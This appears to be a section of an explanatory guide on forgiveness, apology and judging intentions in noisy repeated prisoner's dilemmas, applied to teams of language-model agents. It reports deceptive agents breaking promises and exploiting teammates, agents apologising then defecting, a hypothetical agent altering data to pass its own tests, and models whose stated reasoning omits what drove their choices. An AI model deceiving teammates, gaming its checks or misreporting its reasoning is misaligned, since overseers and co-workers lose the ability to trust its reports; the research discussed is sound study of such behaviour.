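Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the rival strategies in a noisy computer tournament and in simulations where successful strategies spread. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against players that had not adapted to noise. Once the others had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat did even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without exposing itself to exploitation. Win-stay lose-shift was not robust. All the errors in this study were errors of execution, which contrition can repair.

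None of this guarantees cooperation. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989), by Robert Boyd, shows that when players make mistakes, both a modified tit-for-tat and permanent defection can resist invasion by other strategies.

### How people play when moves go wrong

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested how people respond when moves sometimes go wrong by accident. Their 384 participants played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner. Each game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round, and in the main conditions each move had a 1/8 chance of being switched to its opposite. Players learned when their own move had been switched, but they saw only what their partner had done, not what the partner had intended.

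A player who cooperated gave up 2 points and gave the partner between 3 and 8, so the benefit-to-cost ratio ranged from 1.5 to 4. At 1.5, the only equilibrium was for everyone to always defect. At the higher ratios, cooperation could also be an equilibrium. Two control conditions used the highest ratio, one with less noise and one with none.

Fudenberg and colleagues distinguished leniency from forgiveness. Leniency is waiting before punishing, which they measured by how often a player kept cooperating right after its partner's first defection. Forgiveness, in their narrower sense, is returning to cooperation after having punished. Tit-for-tat is forgiving but not lenient, because it punishes at once and stops as soon as the other player cooperates. A version of grim trigger that waits for two consecutive rounds with a defection and then defects for good is lenient but not forgiving. Tit-for-two-tats,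 which defects only after two defections in a row, is both.

A lenient team member treats the first deviation as a possible accident and waits for more evidence before deciding whether there is anything to forgive. Forgiveness comes later, after the team has concluded that a member committed a breach.

The table gives percentages from each participant's last four games.

| Benefit ÷ cost | Error rate | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness |
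|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5** | 1/8 | 54 | 32 | 17 or 29 | 15 |
| **2** | 1/8 | 75 | 49 | 63 | 18 |
| **2.5** | 1/8 | 79 | 61 | 67 | 33 |
| **4** | 1/8 | 76 | 59 | 66 | 32 |
| **4** | 1/16 | 87 | 82 | 77 | 47 |
| **4** | 0 | 83 | 78 | 42 | 19 |

People were far more lenient when cooperation was worth sustaining (though the paper gives two different figures for leniency at the lowest ratio). They were also more lenient with noise than without it, and many explained afterwards that they had attributed a first defection to error. But leniency was somewhat higher at an error rate of 1/16 than at 1/8, which Fudenberg and colleagues found surprising and did not explain.

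The researchers inferred strategies by finding the mixture of 20 candidates that best fitted the moves players had intended. At the highest ratio with an error rate of 1/8, they estimated that 23% of players always defected, 20% used tit-for-two-tats, 7% used tit-for-tat, and 12% waited for two defections in a row and then punished twice. They found no sign of win-stay lose-shift, although it was an equilibrium in that condition. Players also seem to have looked back further than generous tit-for-tat does, because most of the observed leniency was better explained by strategies that count recent defections than by strategies that excuse some at random. The estimates come from a few short games per person, and the method could miss strategies used by fewer than about 5% of players.

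The researchers then simulated how much each strategy would earn against the estimated mix of strategies. Wherever cooperation could be an equilibrium, a lenient strategy earned the most of those in use. At the highest ratio, tit-for-two-tats earned 29.67 points per game, grim trigger 23.99 and permanent defection 21.04. Tit-for-tat earned 29.01, 2% less than the best. In games of about eight rounds against opponents using various strategies, leniency mattered less than avoiding permanent punishment.

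Leniency can also be exploited. A player that alternates between defecting and cooperating never intentionally defects twice in a row, so tit-for-two-tats punishes it only by accident. Hardly any participants played this way. Defecting in the first round and then playing tit-for-two-tats would have earned slightly more than any strategy they used, but nobody seems to have found it. Language-model agents may behave differently, and training that rewards an agent's own score could well lead it to find such exploits. A team that always excuses a first deviation should therefore count each member's deviations across the whole session, without resetting the count when the member cooperates.

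In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar give an example of noise in which a person can't answer an email because the local network is down. Such noise reduced people's cooperation when their partner followed strict tit-for-tat, and the researchers recommend generosity.

### Teams of more than two

A's punishment of B harms only B in a pair, but in a larger team it may also harm C. If A stops copying records until B restores the old format, C also loses the data for its reports and may respond to A's defection by defecting too.

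Suppose all three play a version of tit-for-tat in which each defects if any other member defected in the last round. B defects by accident in round 2. In round 3, A and C defect, while B cooperates because neither of them defected in round 2. In round 4, all three defect because each saw another member defect in round 3. They keep defecting until enough of them cooperate by accident at the same time. Two agents would only have taken turns defecting after such an accident.

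A team of three needs to forgive more often than a pair does. Suppose each member lets a round with defections pass with probability g = 1/3. After B's accident, A and C each defect with probability 2/3, so one defection causes an average of 4/3 more in the next round, and the number of defections tends to grow before it falls to zero. On average, about 27 further defections follow the accident, compared with two in a pair. In general, one defection among n members causes an average of (n − 1)(1 − g) in the next round. To keep this below one, g must exceed 1/2 with three members and 3/4 with five. With these payoffs, the most a pair could safely forgive was 1/3, so a team that punishes by withdrawing cooperation from everyone may be unable to forgive enough accidents and still deter selfish members.

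The problem can arise even when members interact in separate pairs. For instance, an agent that has just been let down by one teammate may be less helpful to the next. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* that stronger forgiveness is necessary when events in one repeated game affect behavior in another.

Aiming the response at the member responsible works better. Taking away B's right to edit the database lets A and C cooperate with each other and gives C nothing to retaliate against. Contrite tit-for-tat can also prevent this retaliation, because C would recognise A's defection as a justified reply to B's.

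This works only if A and C agree about who has a bad record. According to *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, well-known rules for judging others sustain cooperation when a central authority assigns everyone's reputation, but work less well when members judge for themselves from noisy information. One misreading leads two members to disagree about a third, which affects how each interprets the next punishment. If A's mailbox shows that B wrote first and C's doesn't, C may see A's patience with B as favouritism. A log that all three can read would remove at least that source of disagreement.

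### When nobody knows the error rate

Noise makes forgiveness more necessary but also reduces how much of it is safe. Take the game in which cooperating costs a player c and gives its partner b. Without noise, a defection by B lowers A's chance of cooperating in the next round by 1 − g. With noise, A sometimes cooperates when it meant to punish and defects when it meant to cooperate, so the drop is only (1 − g)(1 − 2ε). B is deterred if the expected loss is at least as large as the cost it saves, which gives

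g ≤ 1 − c/(δ(1 − 2ε)b).

With δ = 7/8 and b = 2c, the limit is 0.43 without noise, 0.35 at an error rate of 1/16, and 0.24 at 1/8. Above an error rate of about 21%, even strict tit-for-tat no longer deters B. A player that underestimates the noise may therefore be generous enough to be exploited.

The Stanford Encyclopedia likewise supports forgiveness only when noise is low. When moves are close to random, permanent defection is the best reply. The encyclopedia also describes a simulation by Peter Kollock in which stingy strategies seemed to do better at high noise, though other researchers objected that the strategies he included were unrepresentative.

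The error rate also determines how much an agent can learn from a single defection. Suppose A thinks there is one chance in ten that B always tries to defect, and that otherwise B always tries to cooperate. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, a single defection raises the probability that B is a defector to 92%. If one move in eight goes wrong, a single defection raises the probability to only 44%, and a second in a row raises it to 84%. Waiting for a second defection before responding therefore makes sense when errors are common, but mostly benefits defectors when errors are rare.

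A player that doesn't know the error rate can still learn about its partner. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a tournament where each move had a 10% chance of changing, and tit-for-tat finished sixth of 21. Tit-for-two-tats beat it, and so did two versions of a program that continually estimated how its opponent responded to its moves. In simulations for *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, players that updated their beliefs about each partner often identified selfish ones after a few interactions. But a few interactions may be most of a team's session if it has only five or six handovers.

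Software agents can sometimes measure the noise directly. If the team's logs record every run of the tool B used, A can count how often the tool has changed a format without being asked. A can also rerun the tool on a copy of the old database. If the copy ends up with two address columns, the tool makes that change by itself, and A only has to decide whether B could have known it would.

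## How language-model agents repair cooperation after a defection

A doesn't have to do all the investigating, because B can also try to earn forgiveness after breaking the plan. This is called repair. B can explain what happened, apologise, compensate the others, or simply cooperate again.

After agent B defects, its teammate A can learn about B's next move from an apology or other attempt at repair only if B would be less likely to make one when planning to defect again. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to cooperate or defect next, and B apologises. If B would apologise 90% of the time whichever it planned to do, A has learned nothing. If B would apologise 90% of the time when planning to cooperate but only 30% of the time when planning to defect, the chance that B will cooperate rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. But B loses nothing by apologising, so it has little reason not to apologise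 even when it plans to defect.

A payment can show whether a defector means to cooperate again. Take the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose A will forgive B once in return for a payment. If B doesn't pay, or defects again after paying, both defect for good. A B that means to cooperate gains 2 points in every later round (3 instead of 1), which is worth 2/(1 − δ) in total, where δ is the discount factor. A B that means to exploit A's forgiveness gains 4 points once (5 instead of 1). At δ = 7/8, cooperating is worth 16 points, so only a B that means to cooperate would make a payment between 4 and 16. A payment can separate the two whenever 2/(1 − δ) > 4, or δ > 1/2, which is also the threshold for grim trigger. If only one more round is coming, cooperating gains B 2 points and exploiting gains it 4, so an exploiter would make any payment that a cooperator would.

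### When people claim a defection was an accident

Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, tested a very simple form of explanation on 312 people. With every move, players sent a message stating which move they had chosen, and they could lie. Games had the same chance of continuing (7/8) and the same error rate (1/8) as in the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues. Cooperating took 2 points from a player and gave the partner 4 or 3, depending on the version.

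Messages raised cooperation in the first round from 47% to 60% at the higher return. At the lower return, cooperation fell from 39% to 28%, though that drop could be due to chance.

The limit on safe forgiveness in noisy games, 1 − c/(δ(1 − 2ε)b), helps explain the difference. It is 0.24 at the higher return and just below zero at the lower one, where even strict tit-for-tat can't quite deter a selfish player. If everyone had been honest, players could have responded to intentions, which would have removed the noise term and raised the limit at the lower return to 0.24 as well. But people who don't expect to gain from cooperating have little reason to be honest about defecting. Among defections where the player claimed to have cooperated, 24% were real accidents at the higher return and 8% at the lower. Based on how often players meant to cooperate, about 10% and 4% of all defections were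 accidents, so defections with the claim were roughly twice as likely to be accidents, but most were still deliberate.

The claim also lost much of its effect when a partner used it twice in a row. At the higher return, players cooperated after 52% of such defections if the partner had cooperated in the round before, but after 16% if the partner had just defected with the same excuse. When a partner with a good record admitted to defecting on purpose, players cooperated 29% of the time.

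Seeing a partner's intention works better than being told about it. In earlier research by some of the same authors, players could see each other's intended moves. The working paper *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games* (2016) reports that messages achieved only part of the benefit of seeing them. So B's log should persuade A more than what B says, provided B can't edit the log.

### Silent agents and agents that can write to each other

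Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, ran a similar test with pairs of agents, all using Gemma-3-12B, a small open-weight model. Each pair played 30 rounds with the usual payoffs. The software reversed one intended move in ten. The agents knew that moves could go wrong, but they couldn't tell which of their partner's defections were deliberate.

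Each agent also had a persona, which its partner couldn't see. Neutral agents tried to maximise their own payoff. Benevolent agents cared equally about the other's payoff and didn't want to deceive. Deceptive agents put themselves first and could consider misleading the other. Agents played one set of games in silence. In the other set, each agent could send one sentence per round after choosing its move, and its partner read the sentence before choosing its next move.

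To see how forgiving the agents were, the researchers put a library of known strategies through the same games and counted how often each strategy would have made the agent's intended move. Silent neutral agents most resembled harsh versions of tit-for-tat, including one that punishes every defection twice. When the agents could send messages, they resembled more forgiving versions, and their chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 0.09 to 0.22. At those rates, a silent agent would spend about 11 rounds in mutual defection before trying to cooperate, while an agent that could send messages would spend between four and five.

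In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to probe the other's strategy. The two then retaliated out of step, much as tit-for-tat players do after an accidental defection, and from round 20 they only defected. In a game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it was defecting this time but hoped they could both cooperate from then on, and in round 18 they did. Tirapongprasert and colleagues interpret this message as marking the defection as an accident, but its wording describes a deliberate choice. The message seems to have worked because the partner could learn from it when to try cooperating again, which neither agent in the silent game could communicate.

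A message about an agent's next move is useful only if it is honest. Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, while neutral agents broke 1.1% and benevolent agents broke none. Deceptive agents promised cooperation in 89% of the rounds when they defected and 75% of the rounds when they cooperated, so their promises were, if anything, a slight sign of defection. A message can carry at most one bit of information about whether an agent will cooperate next, since the answer is yes or no. Messages from neutral and benevolent agents each carried about half a bit, and those from deceptive agents carried 0.02 bits.

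An agent in a pair can stop cooperating with a liar, but this is harder in a group. In another experiment, four agents shared a supply of apples that lasted only if enough of them gave up harvesting to clean. Allowing messages raised the earnings of a lone deceptive agent among three benevolent ones from 3.76 to 7.13 points a round, while the earnings of each of the others fell from 2.14 to 1.38. The deceptive agent often promised to clean and then harvested instead, and the others had no way to exclude it. If A and C accept B's explanation, they should still be able to take away B's editing rights later without stopping their own work.

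### Does the result depend on the prompt?

These results come from one small model and one wording of each persona, and small changes in wording can greatly affect cooperation. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*) ran ten-round prisoner's dilemmas between two agents and varied only how the prompt presented the same information. Rewriting a persona from plain prose into a descriptive list reduced cooperation between GPT-5.2 agents from 98.2% to 23.0%.

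The table gives the largest change in cooperation, in percentage points, from each kind of rewriting. An asterisk marks a change that could be due to chance.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Persona format** | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| **Framing of the game** | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| **Format of the history** | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

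Persona format is the main worry. The format of the history made a reliable difference only for GPT-5.2, and that difference was small. The amount of history an agent sees is a separate issue. In a three-player game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), an agent that saw only the last two rounds kept trying to cooperate even when it was outnumbered by agents that saw 80 rounds.

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), Ye and colleagues argue that a claim should be no stronger than the robustness tests behind it. By that standard, the figures of 0.09 and 0.22 apply only to Gemma-3-12B with those prompts. The difference between them is more reliable than either figure because the personas were the same with and without messages, but another persona format could still shrink or remove it.

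Evidence from other models and framings is the best reply to this doubt. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari's *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) tested four other small models in four games, each described in six ways, such as a business deal or a team project. Agents changed their move from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. In the prisoner's dilemma, messages made play significantly steadier in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and framing. Agents also cooperated more with messages than without them.

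Much of that average comes from two models that switched moves almost every round without messages. In at least two of the games, both agents mostly switched together, from mutual cooperation to mutual defection and back, whereas two tit-for-tat players would take turns defecting. Across the four games, messages made play less steady in five of the 96 combinations. Most of these had a social or team framing, which is a concern for anyone building a team. The experiment didn't look at recovery from a defection either.

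This and the results from people make it fairly safe to conclude that honest messages help two players who would both gain from cooperating, though how much they help is uncertain.

### Apologies, free and paid for

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) studied what four stronger models do after a defection, using 8,640 records of two agents each. Both agents in a record ran on the same model. The researchers told the agents how the opening round had ended instead of letting them play it, so that every model faced the same situations. Each agent then decided whether to apologise and, if so, wrote a short message. After seeing each other's decisions, both agents chose their next move, which ended the trial.

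Scores were penalties, so lower was better. In one version, an agent that defected against a cooperator got 0 and the cooperator got 10. Both got 2 if they both cooperated and 6 if they both defected. Two other versions changed the penalties for cases where both agents made the same move.

The table covers free apologies. Apology rates are for agents that knew only the last round's result, and the other columns also include agents that knew about one earlier round.

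| Model | Apologised after exploiting the other | Then cooperated | The other then cooperated | Cooperated after apologising for mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 57% | 73% | 76% | 79% |
| **GPT-5.5** | Nearly always | 96% | 66% | 100% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | Nearly always | 99% | 46% | 99% |
| **Mistral Large 3** | Always | 48% | 21% | 49% |

After exploiting another agent, Claude agents cooperated 73% of the time if they apologised and 41% if they did not, so their apologies were informative. After mutual defection, an apology from Mistral agents was a bad sign, because they cooperated 49% of the time if they apologised and 94% if they did not. GPT-5.5 and Gemini agents kept their word but apologised almost every time, so a partner that already knew the model would learn almost nothing from an apology.

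In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take on part of the other agent's penalty. The next table shows what happened after an agent that had exploited the other did this.

| Model | Trials with a payment | Average payment | Payer cooperated | Recipient cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% | 21% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
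| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Mistral Large 3** | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% | 3% |

Mutual cooperation requires both the apologising agent and the recipient to cooperate, and which of them failed to do so varied by model. GPT-5.5 and Gemini agents nearly always cooperated after apologising, whether or not they paid, so the outcome depended on the recipient. Gemini recipients cooperated in all eight trials with a payment but only four of the 22 without one. A payment of five splits a ten-point penalty equally, and one Gemini agent wrote that it was doing this to prove it wanted to cooperate. Recipients may well have responded to that sign of willingness. But the agents chose when to pay, so something else, such as the version of the game, could have led to both the payment and the cooperation. GPT-5.5 agents skipped the payment only once, so their trials can't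 show whether paying made a difference.

With Mistral, repair failed mainly because the recipient wouldn't cooperate. Mistral agents that had been exploited defected in 59 of 60 trials in this experiment, so a payment had almost no chance of working. With Claude, the payer often defected. Some Claude agents seem to have confused cooperation with defection. One paid two points and urged both sides to choose the option that was actually defection, and both did. The published examples don't show how common this confusion was.

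Ufeoshi and colleagues gave every model the same prompts, and another prompt might change how the models compare. The finding that agents can apologise, and even pay, and then defect is safe, because clear examples are enough to establish it. The idea that payment wins back a Gemini or GPT-5.5 partner is still a guess. With only one further move, the experiment can't show whether restored cooperation lasts. The payments didn't count towards any later score, so they cost the agents less than they appeared to.

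### Repair without words

An agent can also compensate the other through its next move. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), two agents running Gemini Pro acted as competing producers, and each unit earned less as their total output rose. They had settled on 3.75 units each, for a profit of 28.1 each. In round 6 the researchers made one of them produce 5.625, which would earn it 31.6 and leave the other with 21.1 if the other stayed at 3.75. The other agent retaliated by raising its output to 5. The researchers then cut the offender's output to 2.5, and the other returned to 3.75. At those quantities the offender earns 21.9 and the other 32.8, roughly the reverse of the profits from the defection.

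The researchers call this cut an apology, though it combines compensation with a return to cooperation. They show a single run, and they controlled the offender, so the run is evidence about forgiving, not about whether an agent would offer such a repair. The other agent may also have been following advice, since the researchers' prompt for a related game told agents to match a cooperative partner and punish an exploitative one.

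If B only goes back to cooperating, A may not trust it again for a while. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured trust by how often agents paid to check a teammate's work. Three agents running the same model played a series of puzzle games with a fourth whose answers the researcher scripted. Checking an answer cost a coin, and acting on a wrong one could be fatal.

Claude Opus 4.6 agents made 4.9 checks per game when they had no memory of earlier games, 1.3 when the fourth agent had always been right, and 2.1 when it had been wrong in the first game and right in the next ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro agents made 2.6 checks with no memory, 0.6 after a perfect record, and 2.8 after the early failure, so the fourth agent lost all the trust that a good record would have earned. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents ended up checking no more than if the failure had never happened.

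The timing of failures mattered more than their number. Sonnet agents aimed 57% of their checks at the unreliable teammate after two failures in a row, compared with 24% when the same two failures were far apart. These failures were wrong answers, and trust may be harder to regain after a broken promise. Even so, B has good reason to be especially careful just after the split. It could repair the half-copied records itself and ask before touching the database again.

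## Whether to judge the intention or the result

How much B has to make up for depends on whether A and C judge it by what it was trying to do or by what the change did to the migration. The two judgments often differ, because the damage depends on timing.

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Good intention** | B splits the column to save the cut-off addresses. A is between batches, and the migration finishes early with better data. | B splits the column to save the addresses. A is in mid-batch, its script crashes, and C's reports omit customers. |
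| **Bad intention** | B splits the column to pass its own tests. A is between batches, and the migration finishes early. | B splits the column to pass its own tests. A is in mid-batch, and its script crashes. |

An accident belongs in the top row, because B was trying to follow the plan when its tool split the column. A and C will think badly of a selfish change that crashes the script whether they judge the intention or the result. They have to choose between the two when an accident or a well-meant change does damage, and when a selfish change turns out well.

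### When players can see what the other meant to do

In the 2012 experiment on noisy games, players saw only their partner's moves and had to guess the intentions behind them. In *It's the thought that counts*, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) showed players both what their partner had meant to do and what the partner had done after every round. The game was otherwise the same, with δ = 7/8 and an error rate of 1/8. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points and the partner gained 3 or 8, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.5 or 4.

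The comparison covered 338 people. Of these, 84 could see intentions, 162 played with errors and hidden intentions, and 92 played without errors. The data for 210 of the 338, including all 162 who played with hidden intentions, came from the earlier experiment.

In theory, players who can see intentions should ignore results. Each can threaten to stop cooperating as soon as the other means to defect, which deters deliberate defection without punishing accidents. Punishing accidents as well wouldn't deter any more defection, because a player who means to cooperate can't make accidents rarer. It would also end cooperation quickly if both players used grim trigger. At least one of the two moves goes wrong in 1 − (7/8)² = 23% of rounds, so their cooperation would last only about four rounds on average.

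The threat also works as well as it would without errors. At the lower ratio, a player expects 0.875 points a round if both mean to cooperate, 2.375 from meaning to defect against a partner who means to cooperate, and 0.125 if both mean to defect. Using these as R, T and P in the condition for grim trigger gives

δ ≥ (2.375 − 0.875)/(2.375 − 0.125) = 2/3.

Without errors the payoffs are 1, 3 and 0, and the threshold is again (3 − 1)/(3 − 0) = 2/3. At the higher ratio it is 1/4 in both cases. Both thresholds are below 7/8, so two players can sustain an intention to cooperate in every round, even at the lower ratio, where they could not if intentions were hidden. No other pattern of play earns the pair more than this one.

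The table gives the percentage of moves that were cooperative in each participant's last four games.

| Benefit ÷ cost | Intentions hidden | Intentions visible | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5** | 32 | 60 | 49 |
| **4** | 59 | 75 | 78 |

When players could see intentions, they cooperated about as much as in games without errors. Rand and colleagues estimated that 77% of players at the lower ratio and 69% at the higher one used strategies that didn't depend on results. Those shares include people who always made the same move, but slightly more than half of all players responded only to intentions. When a partner's intention and move differed, players followed the intention 82% of the time.

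When cooperation was well rewarded, the exceptions were the roughly 19% of players who excused an attempted defection if it happened to come out as cooperation. Their strategy scored 37.5 points a game, almost as many as the best strategy's 37.7. When cooperation was poorly rewarded, the exceptions were the roughly 15% who counted an accidental defection as a real one, though they waited for two in a row before retaliating. The evidence for the lenient group is weaker, because players in the well-rewarded games cooperated after 36% of attempted defections that failed and 28% of those that succeeded, a gap that could be due to chance.

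Rand and colleagues suggest two reasons why players punish accidents. Players may dislike earning less than their partner, or they may fear that a partner who has made a mistake will expect retaliation and defect first. Players kept punishing accidents as they gained experience, and the share who took both intentions and results into account was higher in the last four games than in the first four.

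### Why people judge by results anyway

People find results hard to ignore even when they have all the facts. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but killed 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died.

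Outcome bias occurs when a result affects how someone judges a decision, even though the result has no bearing on the decision's quality. In a study by Baron and Hershey, students judged a physician's decision after learning that the patient had died. They knew everything relevant that the physician had known, so they could learn nothing from the death about whether the decision was sound. When Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether they should take results into account, seven said no, but those seven showed the bias too.

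Even the results of options that nobody chose affected people's ratings. In another experiment, people used a scale from −30 to 30 to rate a decision to take $100 instead of an even chance of $200. They rated it 18.1 when they learned that the gamble would have lost and 12.4 when they learned that it would have won. An agent that keeps to the plan could likewise be rated lower if its teammates later learn that breaking it would have saved the addresses.

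The finding has held up in much larger samples. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) showed each of 692 people only one version of the heart case, so nobody could remember and repeat an earlier rating. The bias was larger than in the original study, and it persisted among people who said results should not count. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, the average rating was 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a death. On average, people still leaned towards approving of the decision after the patient died, but less strongly.

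In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game*, Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009) tested whether people also punish bad luck. One player divided $10 by choosing and rolling one of three dice. On the selfish die, four faces gave that player all the money, one split it equally, and one gave it all to the other player. The other dice favoured an equal split or a generous one, but any die could produce any result. The second player could raise or lower the first player's earnings by up to $9, at no cost, and had to say in advance how they would respond to each combination of die and result.

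Of the 30 second players, 11 responded only to the result, 14 responded to both the result and the choice of die, and five responded the same way every time. Nobody responded to the choice of die alone. A selfish result reduced the payment to the first player by $4.29 on average compared with an equal split, while choosing the selfish die instead of the fair one reduced it by $1.47.

About half of the effect of results seems to come from a wish to even out earnings. When the first player had to roll a die with equal chances of all three results, a selfish result still reduced the payment by $2.17. Cushman and colleagues attribute the other $2.12 to control, meaning that people hold others accountable for results they could influence, even unintended ones.

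Players probably behaved differently in the two games because punishing an accident in the repeated game put later cooperation at risk, while Cushman's players met only once and punished for free. How the accident is described may also matter. Rand and colleagues surveyed 96 people about a player who chose to cooperate but ended up defecting. Respondents saw the defection as less intentional when the instructions called it an error (2.3 on a seven-point scale) than when the instructions presented the same chances as a lottery (3.3).

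Whether people judge the intention or the result also depends on what they are deciding. *To Punish or to Leave* (Martin and Cushman, 2015) used a similar game with two dice and let 31 people reward or punish. Fourteen took account of the choice of die, and 14 took account of the result. Another 31 people decided whether to play again with the same partner or switch to a new one. Of these, 24 took account of the die and only eight took account of the result.

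Martin and Cushman explain that intentions predict what a partner will do next better than results do, but that punishing even an accident can teach the partner to avoid it. They admit that someone who has already chosen the fair die has nothing to learn from punishment, and think people punish anyway out of a habit that is generally useful. A and C could still separate the two decisions. B's intention should count for more when they decide whether B keeps its editing rights, and the result should count for more when they decide what to repair and whether to lock the format while a batch is running.

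### Results as evidence

The best argument for judging by results is that A and C can see them but can't see B's intentions. Baron and Hershey accept this argument when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a reason to deceive. In that case, the result is a clue to how the decision was made.

Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B checked for a running batch before changing the format. The change crashes the script 10% of the time if B checked and 40% of the time if B didn't. After a crash, the chance that B didn't check rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 80%. If all goes well, it falls only to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9) = 40%. With these numbers, a crash is stronger evidence that B didn't check than a smooth migration is that B did.

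If the log records whether B checked, the result adds no evidence about that, and a team that still counts it has an outcome bias. The case for judging by results is therefore strong when a team keeps poor records and gets weaker as the records improve. Judging by results also holds B responsible for A's schedule, since the same change would do no harm between batches.

### What counts as evidence of an agent's intention

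The players in the repeated game learned each other's intentions from a computer that was never wrong. A team of language-model agents has to infer a member's intentions from its written reasoning, messages and record, all of which are less reliable.

Written reasoning can leave out what drove a decision. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) describes tests in which models chose between two answers whose labels the researchers varied. In one comparison, GPT-4o, an older model, picked the first answer 18 percentage points more often when the labels credited it to an expert and the other to an unknown source than when the labels were swapped. The models' explanations did not cite the source as a reason. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that explanations also left out labels marking an answer as new, and cites earlier research in which models justified decisions with reasoning they had not used.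 So B's billing tests may have been the cause even if its reasoning never mentions them.

An agent's written reasoning is better evidence of a bad intention than of a good one, because an agent has little to gain from inventing a plan to break a promise. In Shi's experiments, most broken promises followed a private plan to break them.

Messages are weaker evidence because the sender can choose them for their effect, and they can sway a teammate that has already checked the facts. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two model judges that inspected the same database migration and confirmed that all 200 rows had moved. One had also received a false assessment from a supposed expert. It deferred to the expert and failed the run, scoring it 0.70, while the other judge gave 0.99. A message is stronger evidence if B sent it before the change, because B couldn't yet fit its reasons to the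 result.

A good record is harder to fake, since B has to behave well to build one. People rely on records when they can't see intentions. In the repeated game, 43% of cooperative strategies used nothing earlier than the previous round when intentions were hidden. When intentions were visible, the figures were 74% and 81% at the two ratios.

An agent's record of keeping to plans in ordinary conditions may not predict what it does when it sees a good reason to break one. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (March 2026), Sauter and Schirmer gave 22 models dilemmas in which one of two actions broke a moral rule. In one, the only way to save a gang's hostages was to kill its leader. They then reworded the dilemmas without changing the available actions or the main consequences. One version spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another vividly described the victims'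 suffering, and a third replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker.

With the original wording, 19 of the 22 models usually followed the rule. Nearly all moved towards breaking it when the wording changed, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Spelling out the benefits had the largest effect on average, although some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, responded more to suffering or closeness. Initially strict models moved about as much as the others. The 132 people in a smaller survey also moved towards breaking the rule, but they moved most when the victim was someone close.

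Sauter and Schirmer asked models what they would do, not how they would judge someone who had already acted. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were also less sensitive to the wording than older ones. Still, A can learn less from B's clean record than it seems if nobody had pointed out to B what it could gain by breaking a plan.

A team can also test an agent's intention in a way that is impossible with people. The study of labels swapped the labels and checked whether the models' choices changed, rather than relying on the reasons the models gave. A could restart B from a saved copy of its context, with the reward for passing the billing tests removed, and see whether B still splits the column. A should repeat the test with several wordings, since small changes to a prompt can greatly alter how agents cooperate.

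### Do models judge decisions by their results?

If A uses a language model to assess B's conduct, the model may also have an outcome bias. One could test for this by giving the model the same log twice and changing only whether the migration succeeded, as Baron and Hershey did with the outcome of the operation.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, reports a related test of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. Models estimated the chance of different outcomes of everyday situations. In separate sessions, they were told that an outcome had occurred and asked to estimate its chance again, setting that knowledge aside. People usually raise their estimates in such tests, but GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at two settings) lowered theirs slightly on average.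 Claude's estimates were 3.9 percentage points higher without the instruction to set the knowledge aside than with it.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out outcome bias. Baron and Hershey told participants the exact risk of the operation, and the participants still thought less of the decision when the patient died. A model could likewise estimate the chance of a crash correctly and still judge B too harshly after one.

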